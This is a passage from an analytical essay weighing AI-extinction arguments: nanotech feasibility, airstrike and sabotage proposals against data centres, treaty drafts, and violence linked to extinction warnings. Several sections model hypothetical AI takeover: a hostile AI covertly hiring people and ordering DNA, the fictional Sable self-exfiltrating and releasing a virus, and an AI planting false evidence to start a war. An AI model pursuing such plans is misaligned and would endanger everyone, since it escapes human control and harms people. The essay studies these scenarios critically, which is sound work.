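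Drexler and Phoenix's best reassurance was that nobody would have a good reason to build a runaway replicator, which doesn't help against an AI that has one. Their point about food is more useful, although Yudkowsky's machines get around it by living on air and sunlight, which are much the same everywhere. But as *grey goo is unlikely* points out, a shortage of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and a machine made largely of any rare element would struggle to multiply outdoors.

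### Ten months with diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who wrote the long study of self-replicating machines, also tried to get one built. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which describes its goal as a box that might fit on a desk, run on electricity, and turn a simple gas such as propane into diamond-like products with every atom in place. Such a box would have to stay plugged in, so even if the project had fully succeeded, it would still have been far from producing a machine that could sustain itself on air.

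Most of titotal's investigation is about what happened to this project. The project's method was mechanosynthesis, making molecules react by pressing them together in an exact position instead of letting them bump into each other at random. The first task was to put two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and take the tool away, which titotal compares to laying a brick by gluing it to your hand, gluing it to the wall and then ripping your hand off.

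The collaboration simulated a tool with two germanium atoms at its tip, which failed to leave the carbon behind in four runs out of five. A version with silicon atoms failed every time. The simulations also suggested that two such tools would fuse if they met tip to tip. titotal found it hard to believe a later paper's claim that the germanium tool worked every time. These results make Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection look less like a straw man, because Drexler's machines must still release the atoms they place, even if they may not need a finger for every atom.

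Only one team tried any of this in a laboratory. Its leader, Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham, had criticised the whole idea in 2004. His project began in 2008, and after ten months on diamond it had produced a few blurry images. The tip of the microscope has to be sharp down to the last atom. Researchers can often repair a damaged tip on silicon by pushing it gently into the surface, but on diamond the team had to take the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. Without clear images, nobody could have told whether a carbon atom had landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and did better, making a tiny switch that the tip could flip by force alone.

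The collaboration planned to learn to place atoms, assemble complex structures under computer control and run many tools in parallel by 2023, and to sell nanofactories by 2030. As far as titotal could tell, it never put a single carbon atom on diamond, and the published work nearly stops after 2013. It had much less money than it wanted, and some research may have continued in private. Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science* mentions a Nanofactory Corporation, where two leading proponents of diamond nanotechnology worked and which the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017.

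Researchers elsewhere have moved atoms on surfaces since 1990, when IBM spelled its name in xenon atoms. But Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet used such a microscope to build even a crude three-dimensional structure. Titotal guessed that, at the current pace, Drexler's nanofactories were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all.

AI might shorten the time needed to develop nanomachines, but titotal expected it to help only modestly over the next decade or so, assuming no intelligence explosion. A program can play a hundred thousand games of Go in a minute, but a good simulation of a few molecules can take weeks on a supercomputer, and the result is still an approximation that somebody has to check by experiment. People have to order the parts, prepare the samples and work out why experiments fail. An AI could try to get a fully automated laboratory first, but people would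 have to build that too. So titotal thought nanomachines would be a poor plan for a hostile AI, and that we would have a very good chance of catching it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* forecast, replied below the article that human progress was irrelevant and asked whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years. He and titotal then compared guesses.

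| Claim | titotal | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying factory made of diamond-like material is physically possible | 0–10% | about 80% |
| Some self-copying machine more impressive than natural microbes is possible, in any material | above 95% | about 95% |
| A million superintelligences could build a powerful nanofactory of some kind in a few years | probably not | about 50% |

Kokotajlo admitted that he had made up his 50%, and suspected that titotal's numbers were no better. He gave only about 5% to a factory made specifically of diamond-like material. Yudkowsky had also moved away from specifying diamond. He wrote in the same discussion that he now mostly says "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people panic about the lack of any known way to build diamond atom by atom. The new term is less exact, since covalent bonds (strong bonds in which atoms share electrons)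 also run along the backbone of every protein. He seems to mean a material with strong bonds in all directions, unlike a protein, whose folded shape is held partly by much weaker forces.

The two also had different scenarios in mind. In titotal's, an AI works secretly through hired people, while in Kokotajlo's, superintelligences have a whole nation of obedient people to run their experiments. That would speed up the work, but titotal replied that an AI that could get a nation to obey it would hardly need nanotechnology. In Kokotajlo's scenario, an AI might build nanomachines after it has won most of the power it wants.

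### What AlphaFold solved

*AGI Ruin* mocks people who used to ask how a superintelligence could solve protein folding without a supercomputer the size of a planet. They turned out to be wrong. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was not a superintelligence, learned to predict protein shapes in a few weeks on 128 specialised processing units. Its lead researcher said that this was much less computing power than many other recent AI breakthroughs had needed (Fortune, 2020). The organisers of the field's main contest declared the prediction problem essentially solved (Fortune, 2021), and by 2022 DeepMind had published predicted shapes for about 200 million proteins (Fortune, 2022).

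AlphaFold 2 starts from a chain and predicts its shape, but the scenario needs the reverse. The AI has to start from a job, find a chain that will do it, and then find many more that fit together into a working machine. Scientists have made progress on this too. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that an AI model had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. That took hundreds of attempts and started from a natural virus, while Yudkowsky's AI has to design something much stranger and get it right after very few deliveries.

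The first half of the scenario, up to the beaker, is therefore much easier to believe than it was in 2008. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, not diamond, so it doesn't make the second half easier to believe.

### Can another weapon take its place?

People who accept Yudkowsky's conclusion often say that none of this matters much, because nanotechnology was only an example. They argue that an amateur playing a chess grandmaster can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it, and that if somebody proves one attack fails, the grandmaster will find another.

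The comparison is persuasive for chess because we have seen the better player win many times, and because chess leaves plenty of room to outplay someone. Noughts and crosses leaves so little room that even a superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old, who always has a move that avoids losing. Nobody knows how much room the real world leaves for a surprise attack on eight billion people. We could find out from evidence like the physical details that titotal looked into.

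Some readers of titotal's article took the opposite view. They argued that if someone insists AI will cause extinction through nanotechnology, then switches to another cause when an expert finds that implausible, people should worry a bit less than before, and less again if the second cause also proves implausible.

How much ruling out nanotechnology would weaken the extinction argument depends on how else a superintelligence could kill everyone. Suppose there are five independent ways, each with a 50% chance of being workable. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5^5, or 97%. Ruling one out lowers it only to 94%. Now suppose that nanotechnology has a 50% chance and the other four have 10% each. The chance that at least one works is then 67%, and ruling out nanotechnology cuts it to 34%. The evidence against nanotechnology is much weaker than a proof, so it might be fairer to lower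 its chance from 50% to 10%, which would leave the total at 41%.

Anyone who calls the example replaceable is assuming something like the first case. Yudkowsky's own words suggest that he should lose at least some confidence. He said he usually chose nanotechnology because people had analysed it in detail, so the alternatives had presumably been analysed less. He can't treat the example as enough to prove the point and then call it a mere illustration when it is challenged. But the objection has limits. Nobody has shown that nanotechnology is impossible, and the 43 items in *AGI Ruin* are mostly about why alignment is hard, which doesn't depend on diamond nanotechnology.

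A replacement for nanotechnology would also have to do more than kill people. Nanomachines would let an AI act quickly and secretly, and then keep running without people. AI runs in data centres that depend on power stations, chip factories and repair crews, so an AI that killed everyone next week would soon lose power. Butler's machines of 1863 needed people for the same reason. A deadly virus could replace nanomachines as the means of killing, but it couldn't maintain the infrastructure an AI needs.

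*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in 2025, deals with this by giving the AI more time. In the book's story, a company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable, which copies itself onto outside computers, raises money and recruits people to work for it. It releases a virus that seems mild at first but later causes cancer. The survivors need AI to find treatments and robots to replace the sick and dead workers, so they hand over more and more of the economy. Exotic molecular technology comes only near the end, when people have little means of resisting. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that events would follow this course. They expect a real superintelligence to do something cleverer that they can't foresee, which is the lower-bound argument again.

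The new lower-bound scenario is better grounded than the old one, since viruses exist and robots are improving. But Sable needs much longer than a week, and somebody might notice during that time. The story also has many steps. If ten steps each had a 90% chance of success, all ten would succeed only about 35% of the time. That figure is too low because a clever AI could recover from some failures, but each recovery would take more time and leave more traces.

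A superintelligence might well defeat humanity without nanotechnology, but doing so within days and without any warning would require nanotechnology or something just as powerful. This matters for Yudkowsky's wider argument because he says people must get alignment right on the first critical try, and his examples of when that try comes include an AI smart enough to build a nanosystem. A slower takeover might still allow no second chance, but it would give people more opportunities to spot the AI and stop it while it still depended on them.

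Laboratories could supply some of the missing evidence. They could track how many experiments a new protein machine takes before it works, and whether that number falls towards one as AI improves. A steep fall would undermine titotal's argument about bottlenecks. For the diamond half, the obvious milestone is the one the collaboration missed, which is using a tool to build a small three-dimensional object atom by atom. The best measure of the book's scenario is probably how long a data centre, and the mines, factories and power stations that supply it, could keep running if no humans came to work.

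## The 2023 call to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike

If people can't count on stopping a superintelligence once it exists, they can try to stop anyone from building it. In late March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, which proposed a small step in that direction. It called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. The laboratories did not pause, and Musk founded his own AI company the same year.

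Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected the people who had signed and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he thought they were "asking for too little" to solve the problem.

### The argument in TIME

Yudkowsky's premise was that if anybody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He called this "the obvious thing that would happen". He had given most of his reasons before, including that an AI could use people's atoms for other things and could develop nanotechnology by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories.

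The letter warned about "human-competitive" systems, but Yudkowsky thought the danger began once AI became smarter than people, and that a laboratory might cross that line without noticing. More than sixty years had passed between the first proposals for AI and GPT-4, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take at least half as long. He also thought that if the first attempt failed, nobody would survive to learn from it, so a six-month pause would be nearly useless if he is right.

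He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, the long computations that produce new models, with no exemption for governments or armies. States would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that do the computing), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use to train an AI. They would lower the cap over the years, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. He might have allowed an exception for AIs trained only on biology, but would have dropped it if it caused any complication.

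The article became notorious for what Yudkowsky wrote about enforcement. If intelligence showed "a country outside the agreement" building a GPU cluster, he wanted other states to fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to say openly that they were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely, and that preventing extinction by AI mattered more to them than preventing a full nuclear exchange.

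Whether the danger of extinction justifies an airstrike depends on the probabilities and death tolls involved. Suppose that striking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country carries a 20% risk of a war that kills five of the world's eight billion people, an expected loss of one billion lives. Counting only people alive today, the strike would save more lives than it took, in expectation, only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 12.5 percentage points. Someone nearly certain of extinction could believe it would, but for someone who puts the danger at 10%, even a strike that removed all of it would be expected to take more lives than it saved.

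People who also care about future generations would accept a smaller reduction in risk, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. But one strike may not reduce the risk much, however large the risk is. If others are evading the ban elsewhere, destroying one data centre only delays the danger.

### How the proposal got shorter

Futurism quoted the airstrike line accurately, in an article whose web address contains the words "bomb datacenters". That phrase is correct in that an airstrike is a bombing, but it omits who would carry it out and under what conditions. Yudkowsky had in mind an alliance of states that had already shut down their own clusters, whereas the phrase could also describe an attack by one person with a truck bomb.

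VICE's headline, "AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI", is harsher but easier to defend. Yudkowsky did rank preventing extinction above preventing nuclear war, though the headline omits his premise that developing advanced AI would lead to extinction. The article wrongly claims that he wanted the world to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept researching AI. He had written that the alliance should use airstrikes and accept the risk of nuclear retaliation.

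VICE also described him as ready to sacrifice billions of people "to prevent The Terminator from happening", although his institute had been trying for years to separate its argument from that film. But VICE also made the serious objection that the most likely targets were the United States and China, because they were leading the race to develop AI, and that neither would tolerate a foreign air force bombing its territory.

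Yudkowsky answered on Twitter that he had meant the allies should be ready to strike even if the country was a nuclear power and threatened to retaliate, not that they should use nuclear weapons first. He still supported the taboo against first use. He wanted the allies to state their intentions well in advance, because he believed that both world wars began when countries failed to make clear what they would fight over. Some LessWrong readers seem to have understood the article itself as a nuclear threat, so not all the confusion came from the press.

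Yudkowsky returned to the subject three years later, after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he recalls that TIME gave him one day to write the article and that he thought he had worded the airstrike line quite carefully. He calls the phrase about bombing data centres a fabricated quotation, and says a conventional missile would be enough to destroy any data centre.

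His new example is North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would want diplomats to tell North Korea that the United States and China were terrified and would destroy the building with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would not let that possibility rule out a strike. The example is easier to accept than his original proposal in TIME because both superpowers are united against a small, isolated country. The original applied to any country outside the agreement, which could have included China or Russia.

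### Laughter at the White House

The prediction reached the White House within a day. On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether the government would regulate AI as the letter's signatories wanted. She pointed him to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of voluntary principles the administration had published the previous October.

Doocy then told her that an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". He asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter in the room and from Jean-Pierre, who told Doocy his delivery was "quite something". "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She replied that "a comprehensive process" was in place,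 and soon afterwards thanked him "for the drama" and took the next question.

One viewer who feared extinction compared the clip to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which politicians and television presenters laugh off two astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. Some of the laughter was probably at Doocy's deadpan question, but Jean-Pierre had no real answer to it. The Blueprint dealt with issues such as discrimination, privacy and the right to reach a person when a system fails. Doocy also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, which Yudkowsky had expressly said was irrelevant to the danger. Neither Doocy nor Jean-Pierre mentioned airstrikes. Fox News asked the National Security Council for comment and had not received a reply more than 24 hours later.

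### Objections from people who shared the worry

Effective altruists who also feared AI wrote some of the most detailed criticism. One asked readers to imagine that China's leader, Xi Jinping, became convinced of the danger and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb data centres in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the Americans would comply at less than 1%, because they would suspect a bluff and expect more ultimatums if they gave in. They would more likely hide their data centres and speed up their research. When the deadline came, China could back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI would be no safer in either case.

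For this reason, one country's threat would probably fail. A coalition that included both the United States and China would be much stronger, partly because it could cut a defiant country off from advanced chips. But the critic argued that if a nuclear-armed state refused to join and diplomacy failed, the coalition would face the same choice between backing down and bombing.

The critic also doubted that airstrikes would be needed, since governments willing to risk nuclear war over AI would presumably also be willing to spend trillions on alignment research, and they could try sanctions first. Yudkowsky would answer that money can't quickly produce thirty years of progress. The critic then objected on moral grounds that if Uganda trained an AI to cure a disease that was killing its people, foreigners could bomb the country for breaking a treaty it had never signed. A hostile AI might also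 exploit the policy by planting false evidence of a hidden data centre and letting the nuclear powers fight over it.

The same critic conceded that the proposal might make sense to someone who thought doom was nearly certain. Another effective altruist put the risk below 20% and called the plan "absolutely insane" at that level of risk. Both critics disagreed with Yudkowsky mostly about how likely extinction was, and his article did little to help readers estimate that likelihood.

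Other allies worried about their reputation. One expected the proposal to fail and to damage their credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. A reader who was less sure of this sent the article to four friends who did not work on AI. One thought it made sense to slow AI drastically until safety measures were in place. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argued that an extreme demand makes moderate ones look more reasonable.

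A handful of friends can't settle this. If the article damaged the cause, it did not stop the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from signing the one-sentence statement on extinction two months later. But they might have signed regardless of the article, and nobody can say who avoided the subject because of the call for airstrikes.

### Does every treaty rest on force?

Yudkowsky's main defence was that he had only been frank about how laws work. People who break a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape. An effective treaty may likewise mean sanctions that starve families, or a war. He cited George Orwell, who thought vague euphemisms helped totalitarian governments win support for brutal policies. Yudkowsky had described the force a treaty might require, so anyone who thought the treaty did not justify that force could now say so.

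In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he adds that lawful force differs from what most people call violence because it is predictable and avoidable. Taxpayers know they can pay their taxes and be left alone, and a government would likewise know it could avoid an airstrike by not building the data centre.

Critics pointed out that few treaties work like this. Countries usually keep them because they want the others to keep them too, or because they fear sanctions. Treaties also normally bind only the countries that sign, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to strike countries that had not. He accepted this point and called the policy extraordinary. He offered Israel's 1981 airstrike on Osirak, an unfinished nuclear reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. Someone else added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected reactor in Syria, which, like the Osirak attack, did not start a war.

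In both cases, however, a nuclear-armed state attacked a country without nuclear weapons. No treaty authorised the 1981 strike, and the United Nations Security Council condemned it. Historians still disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb or pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret programme. These cases show that states sometimes bomb technology they fear, but they are poor evidence that anyone could safely bomb a data centre in Russia.

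Yudkowsky prefers to compare his ban with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which has gone better than many people expected in the 1940s, and without a world dictatorship. But that effort failed to stop India, Pakistan and North Korea from building the bomb after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. The world has survived those failures, but on Yudkowsky's premise it would not survive even one with superintelligence, so his ban would have to work better than nuclear non-proliferation has. That helps explain why he wanted to threaten force so openly.

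### Sabotage as deterrence

Two years later, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had much better connections in Washington, discussed attacks on data centres in calmer language. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argued that the great powers were already approaching a standoff they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They modelled it on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power dares attack because the other could destroy it in return.

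Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has a wider appeal than Yudkowsky's proposal because a government that thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can still accept the argument, as long as it fears its rivals. A state that races to build a superintelligence endangers its rivals if it loses control of the machine, and can dominate them if it keeps control. Either way, they have a reason to sabotage the project, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start.

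Hendrycks and colleagues described a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. States begin by spying on AI developers. They then sabotage projects secretly, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then "kinetic attacks" on data centres, which means bombs or missiles. The last step is wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues thought kinetic attacks were probably unnecessary, and wanted states to get better at cyberattacks so they could avoid kinetic ones. They also recommended building data centres far from cities in case states used missiles anyway.

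They saw little chance of protecting a project from attack. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies and hackers could still get in. They rejected a voluntary moratorium because, like Yudkowsky, they expected states to break any treaty that lacked "the threat of force".

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is rather loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually and in secret, and its rivals have to act before it succeeds, so they must guess when. This looks more like Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's Osirak reactor than like the Cold War. Secret sabotage also doesn't deter a developer who blames the ruined training run on a software bug.

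Hendrycks and colleagues partly addressed these problems. They wanted states to make the escalation ladder clear to each other in advance, and to allow inspections so that rivals could tell an attempt to build superintelligence from a data centre running ordinary chatbots. Agreeing to both measures would take states much of the way to a treaty.

### The treaty drafts

Others had already started drafting such a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a moratorium that borrows from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on chemical weapons. Two years later, MIRI published its own version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for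 decades.

The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations it uses. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10^24, so the draft would prohibit runs of a size that companies had already carried out. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take roughly two years to reach the upper limit and a week to reach the lower one.

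These limits would not hold for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and developers could then train it without needing approval. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills, and governments would encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse some of these powers, but they think a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously.

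Enforcement begins with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those fail, countries could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". That wording could cover an airstrike but doesn't mention one. Yudkowsky had said he was trying to avoid this kind of diplomatic language.

| | Yudkowsky | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
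|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster | A rival's project threatens to dominate others or escape control | Someone works towards superintelligence in defiance of the ban |
| Who acts | An alliance of states that has banned large training runs | Any rival state, with or without a treaty | Members of a coalition led by the United States and China |
| Target | The data centre | Developers' devices, training runs, power supplies and data centres, then targets unrelated to AI | The forbidden project and its supply of chips |
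| Escalation | Airstrike, accepting some risk of nuclear war | Spying, secret sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack, wider hostilities | Diplomacy and sanctions, then unspecified means of disruption |

Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI want much the same ban and differ mainly in how plainly they describe the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues start with gentler methods, but they expect any state to attack a project on its own judgement, without an agreement defining what is forbidden. Their scheme restrains force less than Yudkowsky's in that respect. It also leaves the United States and China as each other's most likely targets, which was VICE's objection in 2023.

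A coalition that included both countries would largely remove that danger, but Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making the rest of the world stop, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

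In March 2026 data centres in the Gulf came under attack for reasons unrelated to AI risk. The strikes support the point that data centres are large and hard to defend. They are much weaker evidence about deterrence, because the attackers were not trying to prevent a superintelligence and the Gulf states had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

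## Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready, under a treaty, to bomb data centres. People acting on their own have also attacked technologies they feared, and critics blame those who told the attackers everyone would die. The earliest case involved fear of grey goo.

### The bombs in Mexico

In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology, outside Mexico City. A group whose name roughly translates as Individuals Tending towards the Wild claimed responsibility. It had already claimed responsibility for a bomb that injured an employee of another Mexican university that April. In its statements the group warned of grey goo, which Drexler himself had played down in 2004.

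A warning about extinction was therefore among the stated reasons for the attacks. But the public knows the group's beliefs only from its own statements, and grey goo was only one of the subjects they covered. The group rejected all technological civilisation in the name of wild nature, and it admired Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski believed that industrial society destroys human freedom, and his justification for killing people didn't depend on self-copying machines. The Mexican group would probably have attacked somebody even if Drexler had never written anything, though perhaps not people connected with nanotechnology.

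Bill Joy had struggled with this connection in his 2000 essay. One of Kaczynski's bombs had badly injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy considered Kaczynski criminally insane. He still quoted a passage from Kaczynski's manifesto because he saw some merit in its reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

### The attack on Sam Altman's house

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belong to Sam Altman. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and hurt nobody. An FBI agent's affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that the attacker was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. According to the affidavit, at about 5 a.m. he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.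 The complaint does not name Altman or OpenAI, but *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that both confirmed they were the targets.

Villalobos describes a three-part document that police found on Moreno-Gama. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he allegedly wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second part, "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction", discusses the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama allegedly explained that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. He also appears to have emailed a similar document to people at his former college that day.

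The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists all the state charges, which include arson of a gate and attempted arson of an occupied building. According to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026), the alleged murder targets were Altman and a security guard, and the state charges carry 19 years to life. The federal charges are attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possessing an unregistered firearm, which under this law includes incendiary devices.

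In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), US Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism "if the evidence shows" that the aim was to change public policy or coerce officials. The Associated Press quoted his promise to treat the attack as domestic terrorism but left out this condition.

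The defence describes a young man in a mental health crisis. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The defendant pleaded not guilty in May, and San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* records his parents' statement that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reports that a court heard on 8 July that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now, and that the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack. The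 judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. No court had yet ruled on the allegations.

Police also searched for a young woman who may have helped him. She had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since such requests are common.

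Neither the second incident at Altman's house nor the shots fired at the home of a city councillor in Indianapolis is evidence about the effects of extinction warnings, because the motives are either unknown or different from the motive in this case.

### What he told the campaigners

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with two groups that campaign against AI. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a halt to the most powerful AI systems and takes its name from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Moreno-Gama joined the group's public server on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI said that he had no role in the group and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though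 it had flagged one as "ambiguous".

Several months before the attack, he also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests outside AI companies. Stop AI says he introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Somebody told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again.

Both groups can fairly say that they did not encourage him. In the second exchange, the forum's rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but nobody there learned why he had asked. A moderator who had kept him talking might have found out, or might have had an unpleasant conversation and learned nothing.

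An earlier case is more awkward for campaigners because it involved one of their leaders. Goldman reports that in November 2025 callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people". OpenAI then told staff there to shelter in place. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during an internal dispute, in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared, and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, had earlier expelled both of Stop AI's founders from her movement because they wanted to break the law in peaceful protests.

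### The argument over blame

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, thinks the violence was predictable. She told Goldman that nobody should be surprised if constant talk of imminent extinction, from Yudkowsky and others, drives someone "to extreme action". She does not accuse the campaigners of calling for violence. Elmore, for example, never advocates it, she says, but keeps "raising the stakes about doom". She worries that young, anxious followers looking for a purpose may conclude that violence is justified, even if the speaker never thought so.

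The reasoning she fears is presumably that if a few named people are about to kill everyone, stopping them looks like self-defence. Yudkowsky's reply is the title of the essay he wrote after the attack, *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. On his premises, any company in any country could build the fatal machine. Killing one executive would leave his company, its competitors and their knowledge in place, so only a ban that binds everyone could help.

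This reply is sound, but it assumes the attacker hopes to stop AI directly. The document that police say they found was also meant to recruit others. Somebody who hopes to start a wave of attacks won't care that one attack achieves little. A wave would probably fail too, because governments would protect the companies and voters would turn against the cause. That prediction is plausible, though nobody has good evidence on how the public would react.

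Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that "violence and intimidation of any kind" had no place in the debate. Elmore, who was on her way to a demonstration in Washington when she heard about the attack, wants "democratic change through democratic means". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, argued that the attack made peaceful organising more important, because organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

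Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, partly agrees with her. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that ignoring their concerns can breed resentment. His example is the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. One historical example can't establish that protest prevents violence, and Moreno-Gama is a counterexample, since he had two groups to protest with. But people who stay peaceful because they found something useful to do don't appear in court files, so the cases we hear about make such groups look less effective at preventing violence than they are.

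Altman responded within hours by publishing a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker. According to the Associated Press, he called fear and anxiety about AI "justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He could hardly condemn the warning itself, because he had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in May 2023. If people who give such warnings in public are responsible for what listeners do, then he is partly responsible for the attack on his home.

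People who sincerely expect a catastrophe also object that they shouldn't have to keep quiet just because a stranger may act on what they say. A warning that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 of the world's eight billion people in expectation, far more than any attack on an executive has threatened. The argument is strong if the warning is accurate and does some good, but uncomfortable because an attacker could use the same arithmetic. Unlike an attack, though, a warning leaves people free to check the claim and reject it.

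People who have a right to warn others still have to decide how to do it. Someone who thinks the risk is 10% should not talk as if extinction were certain. Someone who is nearly certain can't honestly hedge, but can still explain why private violence would not help and avoid presenting a handful of executives as the whole problem.

### What so few cases can show

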